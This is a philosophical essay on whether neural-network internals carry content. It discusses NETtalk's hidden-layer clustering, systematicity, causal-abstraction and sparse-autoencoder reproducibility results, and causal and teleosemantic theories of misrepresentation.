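A researcher can inspect every response when there are only 24 possible people, but not when the inputs are English spellings. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, trained a network called NETtalk to turn written words into phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. It took in seven letters at a time to pronounce the middle one, because a letter's sound depends on its neighbours, as with the *c* in "cat" and "city". The network had 203 input units, 80 hidden units and 26 output units. After training on a passage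 of a child's speech, it gave the right phoneme for 95% of the letters in that passage and 78% in a further passage it had not seen. Sejnowski later reported that a version with an eleven-letter window, trained on 18,000 words, reached 92% on 2,000 new words.

To study the hidden layer, Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged its 80 activations over all occurrences of each pairing of a letter with a sound, such as *c* pronounced as *k*. This gave 79 patterns. They then used hierarchical clustering, which joins the two closest patterns into a group, then the next closest patterns or groups, and so on until everything belongs to one tree. For example, in a layer with only two units, suppose *p* produces (0.9, 0.1), *b* produces (0.8, 0.2) and *a* produces (0.1, 0.9). The distance from *p* to *b* is 0.14, while both are about 1 away from *a*, so clustering joins the two consonants first and then adds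 the vowel.

In NETtalk, the largest division in the tree was between vowels and consonants. *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* found the same main division when it added factor analysis, a method for finding a few dimensions behind the variation in many units. Sejnowski and Rosenberg also trained networks from three random starting points and got much the same tree each time, although the weights were completely different.

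This analysis assumed that the pattern across the whole layer carries the content, that nearby patterns represent similar things, and that an average fairly represents the many different words that went into it. Clustering also produces a tree from any set of patterns, even random ones, so the evidence is the match between the branches and something independently known about English.

That match is less surprising because the researchers had designed the output code. Its units stood for features of speech, such as voicing and the place where the mouth closes for consonants, and height for vowels. A hidden layer that has to produce such different codes for vowels and consonants will probably separate them. The family-tree network is better evidence of discovery because its designers gave it one unit per person and no code for generation or nationality.

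### Structure in the network or in its data

Clark saw these methods as a way to return to high-level explanation. He called a fully interpreted cluster analysis "the nearest connectionist analogue to a classical competence theory". Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, argued that such an analysis might reveal very little about the network.

Thornton's main case was a network by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman, which learned to predict the next word in simple sentences. Elman clustered its hidden activity and found groups that matched grammatical categories and kinds of meaning. Steven Finch and Nick Chater then obtained very similar groups without a network. They counted how often particular words appeared one or two places before or after each common word in a large collection of messages from electronic discussion groups. When they clustered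 words with similar counts, they got recognisable categories of grammar and meaning, in some cases better than Elman's.

Thornton concluded that such analyses are primarily about the statistics of the training environment. This is a fair warning, but it goes too far, because a network could have failed to pick up the categories available in the text. Finch and Chater inferred that Elman's network was sampling those statistics successfully, which is a claim about the network. Their result does undermine the inference that, because the activations fall into nouns and verbs, the network predicts words by treating them as nouns and verbs.

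NETtalk's behaviour gives some evidence for that kind of step. Early in training, it produced nearly the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, which sounded like babbling. So the distinction between vowels and consonants appeared in its speech as well as in its hidden layer. Sejnowski and Rosenberg damaged the network by changing its weights at random, and its performance declined gradually. But they did not test whether the hidden-layer pattern determined the speech, for example by moving the pattern for a *p* towards the vowels to see whether a vowel came out. Researchers now run such targeted interventions routinely.

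### Parts that can be recombined

Even if NETtalk uses its vowel region, it cannot represent a statement about vowels. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that such networks lack something essential to thought. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, a property they called systematicity. The classical explanation is that both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. The farmer's program works this way. If it can hold WOLF(A7) and IN-FIELD(A8), it can also hold WOLF(A8) and IN-FIELD(A7), and WOLF means the same thing wherever it occurs.

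A network does not necessarily use the same unit for a person in every role. In the family-tree network, Colin has one unit in the input layer for when he is the person asked about, and a different unit in the output layer for when he is the answer. The network learns the connections of each unit separately, so it can learn that Jennifer is Colin's aunt and still need another example to learn that Colin is Jennifer's nephew.

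In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of a later book by Clark, Stich (1994) describes two cases in which even a concept's pattern varies with context. One of Smolensky's networks represents scenes involving coffee but has no single pattern for coffee, because each pattern carries traces of its scene. In Elman's network, every occurrence of a word has its own internal pattern. Clark counted this sensitivity to context as a strength, but Fodor and Pylyshyn held that parts whose contributions shift in this way cannot explain why thoughts recombine so reliably.

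They added that an engineer could wire a network so that it does contain stable, recombinable symbols. Such a network, they argued, would merely implement a symbol system, so psychologists could ignore its wiring just as a programmer ignores transistors.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, reply that connectionists had often tried to put structured representations into networks, so structure could not be what divided the two sides. They accept that connectionism is a theory of implementation but deny that this makes it irrelevant to psychology. One of their arguments is that the brain's speed rules out some programs. Brain cells are so slow that a mental process lasting under a second can have only about 100 steps in sequence. A program that added two numbers by repeatedly taking 1 from the second and giving it to the first would need a million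 steps to add a million to a million, yet most people can do that sum in less than a second.

Their argument about damage bears more directly on content. Suppose a network gives "peach" and "apricot" similar patterns. If damage blurs the pattern for "peach", the network will probably settle on "apricot", which is close in meaning. A program that stores arbitrary codes in many places can also survive some damage, but its errors need not be related in meaning to the correct answer. So the form of a vehicle can help explain errors even when the symbol-level description is correct.

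This is a good reply to the claim that implementation doesn't matter. It is weaker on whether trained networks have recombinable parts, because a designer's attempt to implement structure doesn't show that learning produces it. Chater and Oaksford do say that learning is the most persuasive attraction of networks, and that Fodor and Pylyshyn never mention it.

Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, agrees that recombinable parts matter but sees a deeper difference in how a system processes its representations. A basic deep network learns to turn pictures of trains into "train" and pictures of cherries into "cherry", but how it handles trains has almost no bearing on how it handles cherries. Shea calls such steps content-specific and contrasts them with steps that follow the same principle whatever the representations are about. For example,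 some game-playing networks have an added memory of past screens and rewards. Given a new screen, they find the most similar stored screens and average their rewards, whatever the screens show. A researcher who correctly identifies a "wolf" pattern in a basic network therefore has no reason to expect that the network can use it outside the mappings it has learned.

Later work on language models suggests that training can produce more general mechanisms. *Reading Made-Up Minds* argues that researchers keep finding features that behave like variables and components that move values between positions. In its author's own experiment, a model reads that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. The essay reports that the model keeps the colour in a general slot that does not record whose view it is, and that a separate small set of directions selects whether a question concerns Anna's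 belief or the real cup. In several families of models, changing that selection switched the model's answer without changing the stored colours.

One author's summary of their own experiment is modest evidence, and a slot that works for cups and colours may not work for everything. If the result holds up, it counts against the claim that trained networks lack parts with reusable roles. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still say that the network implements a symbol system. But nobody wrote these symbols in, so researchers have to establish by experiment what each one stands for.

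### Ramsey's demand

Stich was less troubled by systematicity than by how little connectionists said about what they meant by "representation". Suppose a pattern-recognising network represents a pattern by its hidden activity. That activity changes gradually during training, so when does it start to represent the pattern? Does it represent the pattern better as the network becomes more accurate? When, if ever, does it misrepresent the pattern? Stich found no answers in Clark's book. He mentioned the philosopher William Ramsey's suggestion that connectionists said so little about representation because the notion played no real part in their theories.

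Ramsey later generalized this, arguing that anyone who calls an internal state a representation should explain how it serves as one in the system. It is not enough for the state to respond reliably to one thing and then cause another. Pulling a gun's trigger moves the firing pin, which fires the round, but nobody needs to say that the pin represents the trigger. Ramsey was more sympathetic to calling a state a representation when the system uses it as a map or model, an idea that similarity-based theories of content develop.

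Ramsey's demand is harder to meet than it may seem. *Reading Made-Up Minds* describes how turning up one feature in a version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, made it claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature affects what the model writes, but the firing pin also affects whether a gun fires. To meet Ramsey's demand, a researcher has to show that content explains something that the chain of causes does not.

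There is a reasonable case that the generation unit in the family-tree network represents a person's generation. Suppose its activity for Colin were changed to the level typical of his parents' generation. If the network then looked for his aunts among his grandparents' generation, we could explain the error by saying that it had placed him one generation too high. Tracing the error through the weights could also explain this one answer without mentioning generations, but it would not explain why similar changes for other people also shifted their answers by a generation, if they did. As far as the published analysis goes, those shifts are a prediction, and testing it would require changing the unit's activity and checking many answers.

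### Whole networks and single units

The family-tree network had six units for encoding people, and its training discouraged unnecessary weights. Modern networks are far larger, and Duede (2023) argues in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* that we have no good general reason to assign contents to their individual units or layers. He means representation in the sense that a scientific model represents its target, such as a weather system or a material. He grants that networks have internal states that represent in the functional sense common in neuroscience, where a state helps a system towards some goal.

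Scientific models differ in how much of their detail corresponds to the system they model. In a simple regression, nearly every variable stands for something measurable. In a lattice gas model, physicists simulate a fluid on a grid whose points correspond to regions of the fluid but whose edges correspond to nothing. The model can represent the large-scale flow, but its details don't support conclusions about what real fluids are made of. Duede thinks a deep network is like the lattice gas. Its inputs and outputs stand for features of the target system, so the network as a whole represents that system, but this does not make the units in between represent anything.

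Duede considers several reasons for thinking that it does. One is that image networks resemble the visual cortex, where later layers respond to more complex shapes. He compares this to saying that aeroplanes fly because birds also have wings. Researchers also use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a network's answer. If the map highlights an eagle's beak, they may conclude that the network has learned about beaks. But a network can also recognise eagles by the blurred backgrounds of wildlife photographs, and researchers often can't tell from the map which it is using.

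Duede also examines the idea that networks build complex concepts out of simple ones because each layer transforms the previous one. He compares this to photographing a painting of an orchard. The photograph may preserve information about the trees, but it represents the painting. If every unit helps to represent every content, adding one training example or repeating the training can change what each unit contributes, so any fixed label for a single unit looks arbitrary.

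NETtalk supports Duede's doubts about units, but it also limits how far they extend. Its three networks had different weights, so a label for a unit in one network would not have carried over to another, yet all three separated vowels from consonants. Shea likewise assigns contents to patterns of activity across a layer rather than to single nodes. Duede's doubts therefore don't rule out stable contents in such patterns, or in the directions that interpretability researchers now study. The Golden Gate result is evidence that at least some of those directions have specific effects inside the model, but it doesn't show whether they mirror part of the world.

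Duede discusses a network that predicted the formation energy of materials. Its early layers grouped chemical elements much as the periodic table does, and its developers took this as a sign that it had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede objects that they had assumed the layers represented such things before interpreting them. The developers could at least compare the early layers with the periodic table. Chemists who hoped to find an undiscovered mechanism in the later layers would have nothing independent to check their interpretation against.

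## Whether too many interpretations fit the same network

The chemists in Duede's example could try different interpretations of the network's later layers until one fit. The more alternatives that would also have fit, the less they should trust the one they found. If almost any interpretation can be made to fit, the fact that one does is no evidence that it is correct. Philosophers have argued for decades that almost any interpretation can be made to fit whenever interpreters have enough freedom, and experiments on neural networks now show how close researchers can come to this in practice.

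### One gate, several functions

An electronic gate has two inputs and one output, each at a low or a high voltage. Suppose the output is high only when both inputs are high. An engineer who takes high voltage to mean 1 will say the gate computes AND, because the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. An engineer who takes low voltage to mean 1 will say it computes OR, because the output is 1 if at least one input is.

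| Voltages in | Voltage out | If high means 1 (AND) | If low means 1 (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

Both engineers are right about every voltage, and they cannot determine by further measurement of the gate which function it "really" computes. But this disagreement is harmless, because their descriptions are equivalent. Suppose one input goes high when an animal is a wolf, the other goes high when the animal is in the field, and a high output sounds the farmer's siren. The first engineer says the siren sounds if the animal is a wolf and is in the field. The second says the siren stays silent if the animal is not a wolf or is not in the field. Both descriptions lead to the same predictions whatever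 anyone does to the wires.

If each wire may have its own code, the engineers can read the gate in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, each giving a different function. Sixteen functions are possible for two binary inputs and one binary output, so eight cannot be read into the gate. One of these is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. XOR has two 1s and two 0s in its output column, but in all eight readings one row's output differs from the other three.

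Now suppose the output voltage varies slightly from row to row, at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 4.9 volts. An interpreter could declare that 0.2 and 0.3 mean 1 while 0.1 and 4.9 mean 0. If high still means 1 on the inputs, the gate computes XOR under this interpretation. She could get any of the sixteen functions this way, because each voltage identifies its row and she can assign it either answer. The gate's output only records which inputs it received, so the interpreter is doing the computing. A siren that responds to anything above 2.5 volts could not use this XOR.

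### A rock that runs a program

In *Representation and Reality*, Putnam (1988) used a similar trick to argue that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a simple kind. For example, a program might alternate between two states, A and B, once a minute. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its temperature and the forces on it keep changing. If we number its states in six successive minutes from 1 to 6, and define A as "state 1, 3 or 5" and B as "state 2, 4 or 6", then the rock alternates between A and B as the program does. These "or" states resemble the contents that cause the disjunction problem.

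An interpretation of a system with inputs and outputs must also match those inputs and outputs. But Putnam thought they were the only real constraint, so an interpreter could attribute to the system any internal organisation that produced the right outputs. If he was right, a claim about how a network works inside would add nothing to a description of what it does.

The mathematician Max Newman had raised a related problem in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). Bertrand Russell held that science tells us about the structure of the physical world, the pattern of relations among things, but not what those things are like in themselves. Newman replied that any collection with enough members has any structure we like. For example, we can arrange a cup, a shoe and the Moon in a chain by defining a relation that holds between the cup and the shoe, between the shoe and the Moon,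 and nowhere else. So if we say only that some relation among the objects has a certain pattern, we say little more than how many objects there are.

Given one activation pattern for each chemical element in Duede's materials network, anyone could define a relation among the patterns that matched the periodic table exactly, even if the network had learned no chemistry. A match is therefore informative only if researchers choose the relation beforehand, for example by deciding to group patterns by the distance between them.

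Philosophers usually answer these arguments by restricting which interpretations count. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, required an interpretation to cover what the system would have done under other conditions as well as what it did. The program has a rule for what follows if it starts in state B, but Putnam's definitions don't specify what the rock would do in that case. Chalmers found that a system with little more than a clock and a dial could still meet this requirement, so he also required separate parts of the program to correspond to separate parts of the system, and those parts to affect each other as the program specifies.

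The usual answer to Newman is to restrict which relations count. Relations such as causing something or being near it hold whether or not anyone lists them, whereas the chain from the cup to the Moon exists only because we wrote it down. The philosopher David Lewis called properties and relations that don't depend on our lists "natural".

These restrictions exclude the XOR reading of the gate, which groups 0.1 volts with 4.9 only to get the desired answer. They allow both AND and OR, but those two don't conflict. For neural networks, we need to know whether researchers can apply similar restrictions, and whether the remaining readings are translations of each other or conflict.

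### Matching a network to an algorithm

Interpretability researchers have their own version of Chalmers's requirements, called causal abstraction. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm and checks whether swapping internal states in the network has the same effect as swapping the corresponding values in the algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested this method on a task with two pairs of items. The right answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm checks the left pair, checks the right pair, and compares the two results.

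The experiment used short lists of numbers, but colours are easier to follow. Suppose the network receives red, red, blue, green. The left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is "no". The researcher then runs the network on another input, whose left pair is red and green. She copies the part of the activations that supposedly holds the left result from this run into the first. In the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the answer becomes "yes". The swap succeeds if the network's answer also becomes "yes". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that succeed.

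To do this, she needs a map that specifies where each value is in the activations. The simplest kind assigns particular units to each value. A linear map can use directions instead. It rotates the activations into new coordinates, lets her swap some of those coordinates, and rotates back. A non-linear map can also bend and stretch the space in complicated ways, as long as it can undo the changes. Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them.

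Sutter and colleagues prove that without this restriction, and under certain conditions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, so finding a match is uninformative. The two most important conditions are that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, as the four voltages did, and that for every possible answter, some activations in each layer would produce it. The network must also have countably many possible inputs and enough units in the right order to hold the algorithm's values. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the inputs, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and supply activations that lead to that answer. Putnam's conclusion about systems with inputs and outputs therefore applies again, even though the swaps were supposed to prevent it.

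The proof showed that such maps exist but not that they could be found in practice, so the researchers trained some. Their first network had three layers and performed the matching task almost perfectly. With linear maps, swaps worked much less often in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network kept the results for each pair. With non-linear maps, swaps worked almost perfectly in every layer, so they no longer seemed to show where those results were kept. Even on an untrained network with random weights, swaps using the most flexible maps worked more than 80% of the time.

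The researchers then tested Pythia, a family of language models. In one test sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". The algorithm records the order of the names and picks the person who is not giving. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, even though the largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. The accuracy of a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's performance, as we would expect if the map was detecting something in the model rather than adding it.

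In another experiment, the non-linear map was doing the computation itself. Its accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in its training, so it had apparently learned about particular names but not how the model handles names in general. Flexible maps also did not match every algorithm to the network in practice. An algorithm that began by copying the first item stayed at around 50% on the yes-or-no task with all three kinds of map, which Sutter and colleagues attributed to their non-linear map not being powerful enough.

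One reason to prefer linear maps is that the next layer of a network usually begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, so it can easily use linearly encoded information. But networks also encode some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps but admit that they cannot justify this formally. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task, so even linear maps may contribute to the result. They recommend linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. Any such result also needs the two checks that exposed the flexible maps, which are testing on unfamiliar inputs and testing on a network with random weights, since even a score of 100% is weak evidence if an untrained network can reach it too.

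Strict rules don't guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to list every candidate explanation of a certain kind. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, had learned XOR, which can be computed in several ways. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. Another checks for "first but not second" and "second but not first". These algorithms compute different intermediate results, so they are not translations of each other as AND and OR were.

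Méloux and colleagues tried both strategies that researchers use. The first is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the whole network's outputs, and interpret its units as logic gates. They required these interpretations to be consistent, meaning that letting the network compute and then translating its activations into 0s and 1s must give the same result as translating first and then computing with the gates. The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for groups of units that pass the swapping test.

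They found no unique answer at any stage:

- Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error.
- A single circuit had several consistent interpretations.
- More than one algorithm passed the swapping test perfectly.
- The same algorithm passed it in more than one part of the network.

The search was exhaustive, but XOR has only four possible inputs, which don't rule out much. If a unit has a different activation for each input, we can read it as a binary variable in 14 ways, which is 2⁴ minus the two readings in which it never changes. Consistency then eliminates some of these. A language model handles far more inputs, so a wrong interpretation has many more chances to fail, but the model also has far more units in which to find an accidental match. Nobody can list all the candidates at that size, so a researcher who proposes one algorithm should at least test the obvious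 alternatives.

### Labels and dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder limits this freedom because its items are directions, which rules out complicated non-linear maps. But someone still has to label the items. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual way of scoring labels would reveal that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, had learned nothing.

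Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. A separate language model read passages in which a feature found by an autoencoder was active and wrote a description of the feature. It then saw passages with certain words marked and used the description to judge whether those words activated the feature. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so that the same word looked different every time it occurred. In the largest model, scores fell close to chance only in this control.

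The labels on the random networks may well have been accurate. Many of the items responded to a single word or fragment, such as "small" or "Fest", so a description that mentions it will score well. A network with random weights still receives different numbers for different words, and it preserves many of those differences. The label "Fest" can therefore correctly describe what an item correlates with without being evidence that the network learned anything.

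Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each item's activity was spread over different words. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. They claim only that a high average score for labels is not enough to show that autoencoders have found what trained models learn, not that autoencoders miss it.

The dictionary also depends partly on chance. A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights, and a number called the seed determines these weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, using the same text in the same order and changing only the seed. Each autoencoder had 32,768 items. Paulo and Belrose matched each item in one with a single item in the other,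 making the pairs as similar as possible overall.

They measured the similarity of two directions by their cosine, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For the directions (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.8, 0, 0.6), it is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. A pair of items counted as shared if the cosine was at least 0.7, an angle of up to about 46 degrees, both for the directions that detect the items and for those that write them back into the activations. Only 42% of the items passed. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders, about 35% of the items in any one had no match in the other eight. Two runs on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 items, shared only 30%.

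Some of the unshared items had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in the titles of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its nearest partner in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher with only the second dictionary might never have found the first item.

When an item fails to reappear, the second autoencoder may have missed something or divided up the same information differently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues investigated this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) with 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 items, trained on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model. For each item in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained an item with a similar direction. They called an item stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the others and unstable if it reappeared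 in at most 5%. Of the items, 52.2% were stable, 9.8% were unstable, and the rest fell in between.

Removing stable items harmed GPT-2's predictions considerably more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which were more often about word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Taken together, though, the unstable items from one run covered much the same region of the activation space as those from another, so they were not just noise. Similarly, two surveyors can describe the same floor without sharing an axis, if one uses north and east and the other uses north-east and north-west.

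Gerasimov and colleagues then made artificial data whose true features they knew. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and another twenty lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the eighty almost perfectly, but each of the twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time. So a feature can be real and still not reappear, because the method finds the plane without finding the directions in it. In such cases, a researcher has better grounds for attributing content to the plane as a whole than to any single feature in it.

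Checking whether items recur also revealed a problem that the label scores had missed. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable items collapsed, although the labels could still score well. This is a good reason to prefer items that recur, but recurrence depends on the autoencoder as well as the network. An older design had only 0.3% unstable items, yet it captured less of the variation in GPT-2's activations (83%, against 89% for the main design at a similar setting). If a method always divides activations in the same way, its items will recur whether or not the network uses that division.

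### Several decompositions at once

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not a complete list of the features that the model really uses. Williams and colleagues question whether any such list exists, and criticise the search for what they call the One True Decomposition. They advise judging a decomposition by how well it serves a particular aim. This advice belongs to explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding something often takes several models. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level. A nerve cell's firing can be a simple event in one explanation and the product of a mechanism of opening and closing channels in another.

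Williams and colleagues apply this to feature splitting, in which one autoencoder's dictionary has a broad item where another's has several narrower ones. For example, one dictionary might have an item for punctuation and another might have separate items for commas and full stops. Pluralists can accept both dictionaries, since commas and full stops are kinds of punctuation, whereas anyone who assumes there is one correct list must reject at least one of them.

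Pluralism helps less with the XOR network. Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour that met the same standards, so the explanations were not meant for different aims. Two explanations may still predict different results from changing a particular unit, and then an experiment can show that at least one is wrong. If they predict the same result for every possible change, it is less clear that any disagreement remains. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept any explanation that lets them predict and control the network. They also discuss stricter criteria for those who think real understanding requires a single explanation. They note that people have a psychological preference for one coherent story, though this preference does not mean that there is one.

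How much uniqueness matters depends on the purpose. The researchers who made Claude claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge needed only one feature that had this effect, and it didn't matter if another dictionary would have divided the features differently. But some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features to verify, for instance, that it will never lie. A single dictionary is a poor basis for such a guarantee if about a third of its features appear in none of eight other runs. Those runs presumably contain features that this dictionary lacks, and one of the missing features might be important.

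In *From Found to Designed*, Shani (2026) uses the results about seeds to argue for building concepts into language models. Shani writes that interpreting a model after training gives the "weakest guarantee that what is found is what is actually there". This is a fair criticism of relying on one dictionary, but Shani underrates the items that recur in nearly every run. Shani also accepts that designing a concept into a model doesn't settle what it takes for the model to represent it, and proposes testing designed concepts for stability too.

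### Whether there is a structure to find

All these checks are more promising if a network has some definite structure for them to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that it does. In their view, a network's internal computations already contain an explanation of its behaviour, and they call the ideal statement of that explanation the ur-explanation. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that the activations it implies at each layer match the network's, which is a much stricter requirement than matching its outputs.

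They also conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms networks use to generalise, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They think mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless this is true. They start from the fact that a network can do well on new inputs only by using regularities in its training data, and regularities allow a short description to replace a long list. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace an endless table of a pendulum's positions. A network that generalises should therefore have some structure that a shorter description can capture, while a network that has merely memorised random answers need not have any.

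This gives more reason to think there is something to find than to think people could understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves observe that a compressed computer file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand. A network might generalise using a compact procedure whose intermediate steps match no concept people have. Ayonrinde has proposed teaching people the concepts they lack, but some might be too complicated to learn.

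Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that each network has only one ur-explanation. The XOR results give some reason to doubt this, although the competing algorithms had to match only a few chosen variables. Requiring an explanation to account for the activations in every layer would be a stricter test.

The conjecture would look doubtful if researchers repeatedly found networks that handle new inputs well but have no adequate explanation short enough for a person to follow, especially if these were the networks that generalise best. Short explanations of such a network would fail to predict the effects of new interventions, and predictions would improve only as the explanations approached the size of the network itself. One network that nobody understands would not refute the conjecture, because someone might explain it later.

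Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less from one seed to another, but the cause may be the autoencoders rather than the models. Hinton's family-tree network slightly supports the conjecture, since ordinary facts about nationality and generation explain much of what it does. But people already had those concepts, and the conjecture also has to hold for networks that solve problems in ways no person has thought of.

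## Content from causes, functions and training history

Even if researchers found the one correct account of how a network computes its answers, and so knew what activates each internal state and what the state does next, they could still disagree about what it represents. Two people who know a fuel gauge's wiring can likewise disagree about whether a stuck needle is wrong, but they can ask the engineers what the needle was meant to show. Nobody decided what a learned state would stand for, so if it has content, the content must come from something other than a designer's decision. Philosophers have looked mainly at what causes a state and at what the state is for.

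### The probability condition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* presents the simplest causal theory as the view that thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them. Fred Dretske gave this idea a precise form in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). He held that a signal carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so is 1 given the signal and less than 1 without it. A doorbell carries the information that someone is at the door if nothing else can ring it. If a faulty wire sometimes rings it, it doesn't carry that information, even when a visitor is there.

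Suppose the researcher's album has 400 photographs, 100 in each of four groups. The direction that seemed to mean "wolf" and then "snow" is active on 200 of them: 95 of wolves in snow, 90 of snow without wolves, 15 of wolves on grass and none of empty grass. Dretske had lawful connections in mind, but these counts can stand in for them.

| What is in the photograph | Share of all 400 photographs | Share of the 200 with the direction active |
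|---|---|---|
| A wolf | 50% | 55% |
| Snow | 50% | 92.5% |
| A wolf or snow | 75% | 100% |

Of these three, only "a wolf or snow" meets the condition. If that is the content, activation on an empty ski slope is not an error, because the slope contains snow. No activation can be an error, since a content that meets the condition is true whenever the direction is active. This is the disjunction problem, which Jerry Fodor raised against Dretske. The forum dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* gives a standard example, in which someone looks out of a window at night and takes a cow for a horse. If a mental state's content is whatever it reliably occurs with, the viewer's state means "horse, or cow at night", so the viewer made no mistake.

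Lowering the threshold doesn't help much. A threshold of 90% accepts "snow" and allows for some errors, but it also accepts "a wolf or snow". The result also depends on the album. If the researcher replaces 90 of the empty snowy scenes with empty grassy ones, the direction is active on 119 photographs, of which 92% contain a wolf and 87% contain snow. The same threshold now accepts "wolf" and rejects "snow", although nothing in the network has changed.

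Dretske proposed that content is fixed during a learning period, when a teacher makes sure the learner applies a new concept only to the right things. Errors become possible once the lessons are over. Fodor replied that this depends on what the teacher happened not to show. If a cow at night had turned up during the lessons, it would also have set off the "horse" state, so the state was already tied to "horse, or cow at night". The same reply applies to a network, even though its learning period is clearly marked. If every wolf in the training photographs stood in snow and every snowy scene had a wolf in it, the training didn't separate wolves from snow.

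Fodor's own solution looks at which causal links depend on which others. Cows at night set off the "horse" state only because horses do, whereas horses would still set it off if cows never did, so the state means "horse". By this test, the wolf direction probably means "snow", since wolves activate it mainly by standing in snow. But snow activates it only by being white, and whiteness activates it only by producing certain pixel values, so a critic can argue that the direction is about pixels. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes the same difficulty for a brain state caused by a dog. The dog causes the state through reflected light and an image on the retina, and causation alone doesn't explain why the state represents the dog rather than the light or the image.

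### What a state is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Only the pumping is its function, because pumping helped earlier animals survive and is why animals still have hearts. A heart that stops still obeys the laws of physics, but it has failed to perform its function. Ruth Millikan used functions of this kind to explain content in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). Teleosemantic theories like hers explain misrepresentation as a kind of malfunction.

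Millikan argues that the processes that use a state determine its content. When a small dark object crosses a frog's view, even if it is only a pellet, certain cells fire and the frog shoots out its tongue. This response helped frogs survive only when there was food in front of them, so the state means something like "food there" rather than "food or pellet", and it is false when a pellet triggers it.

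Fodor objected to this too. As Cappelen and Dever (2021) explain in *Making AI Intelligible*, he argued that if all and only flies are small, dark, flying things, evolution gives no reason to say that the frog represents flies rather than small, dark, flying things. Millikan can answer that the catch was useful because it was food, not because it was dark. But other teleosemanticists, such as Karen Neander, look at what the frog's detecting cells are built to respond to, which favours the content "small, dark and moving".

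Their disagreement affects what the wolf direction means. Later layers use the direction to raise the score for the answer "wolf", which helped in training only when the photograph was of a wolf. On a theory like Millikan's, the direction therefore plausibly means "wolf", despite its 90% false-alarm rate on empty snow. On a theory like Neander's, it more plausibly means "snow", because that is what it learned to detect. Unlike the probability condition, both theories allow the direction to be wrong, but they differ on which photographs it gets wrong.

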